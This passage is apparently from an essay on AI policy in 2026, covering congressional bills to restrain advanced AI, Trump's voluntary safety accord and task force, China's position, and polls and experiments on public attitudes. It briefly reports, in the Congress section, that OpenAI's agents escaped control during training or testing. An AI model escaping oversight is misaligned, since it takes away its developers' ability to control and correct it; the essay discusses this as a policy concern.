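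The same companies were raising money at enormous valuations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors set out a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Officials therefore heard about the potential rewards and the dangers from the same people in the same month.

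Two proposals in Congress would restrain development at home. The milder one is a draft by John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, and his colleagues Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, sets out its terms as Reuters reported them:

- Developers of the most advanced models would have a legal duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
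- The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- Federal law would override state AI laws.

The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing about how much power the government should have. Cruz said they were addressing catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. As in the chip rules, the concern is WMD that AI might help people build. A power to block releases would also fail to prevent loss of control before release, because a system could escape during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

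The other proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman. They announced it on 3 September, six days before Coxon's resignation, and presented it as a response to the escaped agents. They also quoted promises from Meta to "stop development" and from OpenAI to "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely.

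Besides banning superintelligence, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. The agency would approve advanced systems before release and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning they would lose their right to exist. According to the official summary by Sanders and Casar, the bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. The summary does not make the American ban conditional on China's agreement.

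The summary's definition covers AI that matches human abilities and AI that could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) gives a higher threshold, AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. Cappelletti reports that employees of several leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

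### Trump's accord and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump at first dismissed the warnings. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he brought the heads of the main AI companies to the White House to sign what he called a "morally binding" accord.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord. By Basu's account, it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. The companies also agreed to work to keep their systems from hacking others, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord mentions future laws only vaguely. At the same event Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly, so his clearest practical commitment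 that day was to more computing power.

Concern about safety was one possible motive, and politics was another. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and voters were angry about data centres. AI executives and investors had also been among the largest donors to a political committee aligned with Trump.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and asked Congress to write the new term into law. If the government officially calls all AI "Super Intelligence", an order classifying superintelligence as a WMD might appear to cover spam filters and hospital software unless it defined the term separately.

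Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He said it would coordinate the government's work so that the United States led the technology, but he did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Clayton's job and the name suggest a security project, but its first tasks were modest. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that it commissioned a study of three areas:

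- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses;
- "model control and accountability".

The last of these is an official acknowledgement that controlling the models themselves is a problem. The task force also told companies to report incidents promptly. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) explains that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system that warns the government of breaches and hacks. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

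In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the bad elements of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The new chip rule took effect the same day. His government was willing to impose binding limits on China's access to computing power but preferred promises from American companies.

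The events of autumn 2026 are some evidence that warnings backed by visible failures can move a hostile president, since the reporting system would restrain companies a little if they complied. They are also evidence that such warnings have limited effect when a leader thinks mainly about a rival.

### China's position and talks with the United States

China's leaders speak in favour of human control of AI while trying to lead in developing it. In July 2017 the State Council set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two months earlier, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. Many observers think AlphaGo's victories helped to focus official attention on AI, which would mean that a demonstration of success did more to speed up China's programme than any warning about danger.

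In October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its chip rules, Xi Jinping presented a Global AI Governance Initiative. It calls for AI to remain under human control and opposes efforts to obstruct other countries' AI development. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, he described AI's risks as unprecedented and asked for early-warning and emergency-response systems. He also called for a national effort to become self-reliant in AI, including in advanced chips.

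Chinese standards officials also address extreme risks in a safety framework they published in September 2025, which covers both the loss of human control over AI and its misuse to spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. China's binding rules are narrower. Since 2023, companies have had to assess and register many public chatbots, but these rules mainly concern the content the chatbots produce and don't limit the size of training runs.

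The one clear commitment to come out of talks between the United States and China is that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva the following May, where the Chinese side complained about American restrictions, and the two presidents made the nuclear commitment in November 2024. Three days later the US-China commission recommended an AI Manhattan Project. The two governments later planned further talks.

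The heads of some AI companies describe their situation much like an assurance game. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar a month later. Both statements appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. However, the companies give up nothing by making such statements until a government tries to arrange the pause.

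### What the public thinks

Americans are more willing than their president to slow AI development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September 2026, reported by The Straits Times, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The poll followed two weeks of alarming news, so concern may have been temporarily high. But the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found similar caution when it surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. In that survey, 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever.

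People may support slowing AI for reasons other than fear of superintelligence. Many communities oppose data centres because of electricity prices and local effects. In March 2026 Sanders and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt on building new data centres until Congress passed a law on AI's dangers. Such a bill could slow AI development with votes from people who had never thought about human extinction.

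In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement, which compared AI with nuclear war, and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more, while 23% of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Someone could agree with the statement and want either restraint or a faster American programme.

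### Experiments that vary the framing

In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe used a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults to test how different messages affect a similar choice. They told respondents about an AI arms race between the United States and China, and randomly gave some of them one of three additional messages. The first argued that America should stay ahead. The second warned that both countries might deploy military AI they could not control, with accidents that might involve nuclear weapons. The third appealed to common humanity.

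Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some advantages.

On average, survey respondents weakly supported both investment and cooperation, and their support for one was almost unrelated to their support for the other. The warning about accidents made people favour cooperation over investment, while the nationalist and common-humanity messages had no clear effect. This supports the idea that danger to the builder is a better argument for restraint than an appeal to common humanity. But the survey took place before ChatGPT's release, when few respondents could have had firm opinions about AI, and it measured their reactions immediately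 after they read a short text.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three larger experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. Participants remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, which may help explain why politicians find it easier to act on child safety than on superintelligence.

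Neither study called AI a weapon of mass destruction, and both questioned the public instead of the officials who would decide whether to start a crash programme. In a more useful experiment, researchers would tell some defence officials that superintelligence is a weapon and others that nobody could control it, then ask each group how much of a budget to spend on building it.
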